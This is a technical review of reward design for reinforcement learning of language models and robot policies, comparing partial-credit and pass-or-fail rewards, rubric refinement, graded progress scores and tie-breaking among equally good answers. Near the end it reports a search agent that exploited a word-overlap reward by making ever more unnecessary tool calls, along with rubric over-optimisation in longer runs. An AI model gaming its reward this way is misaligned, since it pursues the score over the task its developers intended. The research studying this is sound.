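The proofs on mediocre outputs suggest that partial credit, though meant to help when full successes are rare, can leave a policy stuck on partly correct answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests this with instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. Shang and colleagues added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, sampling 96 outputs per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

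When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with half credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. Both rewards tended to work well when it initially followed the two instructions about equally often. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Suppose a policy follows the easy instruction in 60% of its outputs and the hard one in 2%, independently of each other. Under the all-or-nothing reward, following the easy instruction raises the expected reward by 0.02, while following the hard one raises it by 0.60. With half credit for each instruction, following either one raises the expected reward by 0.5. But the outputs vary much more in whether they follow the easy instruction, which accounts for 92% of the reward variance, so the first updates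 mostly teach the policy to follow that instruction.

This doesn't explain why the policy stays stuck, because once it always follows the easy instruction, its outputs differ only in whether they follow the hard one, and both rewards rank them identically. The policy stays stuck only if it has meanwhile become much less likely to follow the hard instruction. If the share of outputs that follow it falls from 2% to 0.05%, the share of 96-output groups with no such output rises from 14% to 95%.

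In the main experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the all-or-nothing reward taught the policy both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even when the researchers fixed the random seed, because small differences in GPU computation affected whether the policy produced enough full successes to learn from. If one output in 10,000 follows both instructions, training with 16 prompts per step and 96 outputs per prompt produces a full success only about once every seven steps.

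Even with unequal starting probabilities, the policy quickly learned to follow both instructions in some pairs under half credit. With some of these pairs, it failed under the all-or-nothing reward. This often happened when the policy almost never followed both instructions at the start. For such cases, Shang and colleagues point to work by Sun and colleagues, who got better results by starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward than by using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

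### Telling the best answers apart

As a policy improves, its reward must distinguish between better and better answers. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that PPO results depended most on how well the reward model could tell very good answers from middling ones, and best-of-N results on how well it could tell middling answers from poor ones. Which language model had written the answers mattered less, with the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and PPO results varying only from 0.53 to 0.65 across four language models.

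PPO's more aggressive optimisation can't fully explain this difference, because choosing the best of 1,280 candidates also requires comparing answers near the top of the ranking.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason why the best answers matter most. They consider the policy that maximises the reward under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, which reweights the starting policy's outputs by $e^{r/\lambda}$. They assume that the starting policy's ground truth rewards vary evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy reward depends only on the ground truth reward and has the same distribution, though it may put the outputs in a different order. All such proxies then lead to the same KL divergence, and the average ground truth reward of the trained policy is

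$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)},$$

where $g(u)$ is the ground truth reward of an output with proxy score $u$. The factor $e^{u/\lambda}$ gives the most weight to outputs with the highest proxy scores, especially when the penalty is weak.

The formula shows how much two proxies with equal accuracy can differ. One proxy reverses the order of the outputs in the worse half, and the other reverses the order in the better half. Each misorders only the pairs with both outputs in the reversed half, which are a quarter of all pairs, so both proxies are 75% accurate. The starting policy has an average reward of 0.5.

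| KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Errors in the worse half of outputs hardly matter once the policy has moved some way from its starting point, but errors in the better half cancel nearly all of the gain. In a more extreme case, a proxy ranks only the best tenth correctly and reverses the order of everything below. Its accuracy is 19%, but it leads to a reward of 0.97 at 2.9 nats. At 1.3 nats the reward is only 0.64, because the policy still writes many outputs from outside the best tenth.

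The theory describes the best policy for a given penalty but not how policy gradient reaches it, so it can't show whether training stalls before then. It also assumes that equally good outputs get equal scores. That excludes many familiar reward model errors, such as giving a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers.

### Rubrics refined on strong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea using rubrics with weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an output meets, so adding criteria can separate outputs that previously tied. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added or refined criteria to capture the difference between them. The answers came from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a mixed pool of strong models.

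They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared the resulting policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B. They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of better answers from Qwen3-8B and on pairs of weaker answers from Qwen3-8B-Base. The general win rate in the table is for a filtered set of everyday prompts.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, better answers | Accuracy, weaker answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
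|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair, weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair, stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs, mixed strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The two rubrics refined on a single pair provide the best evidence for the theory. Using the stronger model's answers instead of the weaker model's raised accuracy on better answers by 3.6 points and lowered it on weaker answers by 1.2. The policy's win rate rose in all three areas, by 3.1 to 4.1 points. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because accuracy on better answers fell slightly while the win rates rose. With 1,000 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so that fall may be due to chance.

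Accuracy on better answers is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong rankings. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to recommend urgent imaging, which only one of them did. A doctor would probably care about this difference, unlike many differences in style.

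GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so that its judgments would serve as the ground truth. The policies also improved on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last set. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. With rubrics refined on several varied pairs, over-optimisation began much later.

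### Progress scores for robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned pass-or-fail reward with learned progress scores on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, scored a video of each attempt in one of three ways: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five grades. The researchers also trained policies with the simulator's exact success signal.

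The five-grade and continuous scores worked about equally well, as expected if five grades keep 96% of the variance, and both did nearly as well as the exact success signal. The learned pass-or-fail reward did much worse. The exact pass-or-fail reward worked well, so the main problem must have been errors in the model's predictions, not having only two grades. One likely reason is that misjudging a near miss changes a pass-or-fail reward from 0 to 1 but may change a progress score by only one grade.

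By the earlier calculation, an exact pass-or-fail verdict that half of the outputs pass can be more closely correlated with quality than a noisy continuous score is. If the score equals quality plus an independent error, this happens once the error's standard deviation exceeds one sixth of the scale. Quality then accounts for less than 75% of the score's variance.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using either human verdicts or a model's scores from 1 to 5 as the reward. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 20 trials.

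| Reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict, pass or fail | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, five grades | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, five grades | 10% | 45% |

The human verdicts had fewer levels than the models' grades but gave the best results. Their lead over RoboReward 8B could be due to chance, since there were only 20 trials, but RoboReward's larger lead over Gemini on the first task probably isn't. Both models used the same five grades, so the number of grades can't explain the gap between them. On a benchmark of 2,831 robot videos, RoboReward 8B's scores were off by 0.67 grades on average and Gemini's by 0.91.

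In the simulated tasks, the accuracy of the five-grade reward models correlated at 0.83 with the trained policies' success. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance from the correct grade, which, unlike accuracy on pairs, accounts for the size of errors. They also compared versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, including one with no task-specific training, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. This kind of comparison doesn't always favour accuracy, though. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy in a similar way but reported that moderately accurate reward models did best.

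### More grades for language models

Direct comparisons with language models show no general advantage for finer reward scales. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a policy with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using tools. One reward required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave partial credit for overlapping words. Over five tests scored by exact match, the policy averaged 48.0 with the exact-match reward and 48.2 with the graded reward. The graded reward did better by 1.2 and 1.8 points on two tests that require combining several facts, so it must have done worse by about two points in total on the other three.

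*R3S* (2026) rewarded translations of mathematics problems according to whether a model could still solve them. A pass-or-fail reward, which required at least one correct solution, led to a score of 47.4% on a multilingual mathematics test. A three-grade reward, based on how often the model solved the translated problem, led to 46.8%. The difference is small, but the paper plausibly attributes it to the difficulty of estimating a success rate from a few attempts. With four attempts at a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is larger than the 0.2 margin that separated the top two grades.

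The largest difference appears in *CoRPO* (2025), which compared ratings from 0 to 10 with a coarser scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. On tasks like those in training, the average score over 16 attempts was 0.37 with the finer scale and 0.56 with the coarser one. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was slightly lower with the coarser scale, at 0.83 compared with 0.85. The policy trained on the coarser scale was therefore more consistent but did not solve a wider range of problems. The paper attributes the difference to small amounts of partial credit weakening the learning signal. But the gap between −1 and 1 on the coarser scale is also twice as wide as its other gaps, so the number of grades may not be the only cause.

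A rubric can divide a task finely or coarsely, regardless of how many values the reward can take. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that smaller evaluators may need more precise criteria, while larger evaluators can work with broader criteria. A detailed rubric can therefore make grading more reliable even if the final reward is only pass or fail.

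### When answers are equally good

If all eight sampled answers are right, a pass-or-fail reward scores them the same, so the policy learns nothing from them. This is a drawback if some of the answers explain the solution better than others. But if they are equally good, there is nothing to learn, and a finer reward can only add arbitrary preferences.

GRPO can make such preferences very strong. If four correct answers score 0.80 and four score 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as in a group with four failures and four passes. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If one of two equally good answers scores 0.1 higher and the penalty's weight is 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised objective raises that answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 7.4.

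On the 102 RewardBench 2 questions with several right answers, a reward model earns extra credit if its scores for the right answers differ by less than the gap between right and wrong ones. Malik and colleagues explain that this keeps the incentive to answer correctly stronger than the incentive to give less varied correct answers. They allow some spread because reward models rarely give different texts identical scores.

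A reward model with a good overall score on the benchmark can still do poorly on questions with several right answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 have similar overall scores, 75.5 and 76.1, but score 67.4 and 88.3 on these questions. Results on this part of the benchmark correlated less closely with best-of-16 performance than results on most other parts did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their downstream tests, which don't directly measure how well a model handles several right answers. Best-of-N also returns only one answer, so an unfounded preference among right answers does no harm on a test that checks correctness.

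Finer scores are also easier for other parts of the reward to override. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied GR³, a method that adjusts rewards for answer length, to stored outputs from training runs. It counted how often the adjustment reversed the sign of an output's advantage, so that training would make an above-average answer less probable or a below-average one more probable. This happened to 11.73% of outputs with the original graded scores, but only 0.30% with the scores converted to pass or fail. Many graded scores are close to the average, so a small adjustment is enough to reverse the sign of the advantage. The comparison didn't include training policies on the converted scores, so it doesn't show how much the reversals would affect learning.

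A graded reward can also measure the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward was the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The policy could learn from differences in this score, but the reward didn't require it to support its answers with evidence or limit its searches. The agent made more and more unnecessary tool calls, and training collapsed. The paper contrasts this with locating an object in an image, where the overlap between the predicted and correct regions is itself the goal, so a higher score always means a better result.

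Finer grades are therefore most likely to help when a policy passes nearly every time but its answers still differ in ways that matter, as in the medical example. Before training, a developer can check whether the differences matter by showing people pairs of passing answers that the finer reward scores differently and asking which is better. If people can't agree, the extra grades would mostly train the policy to favour one good answer over another.
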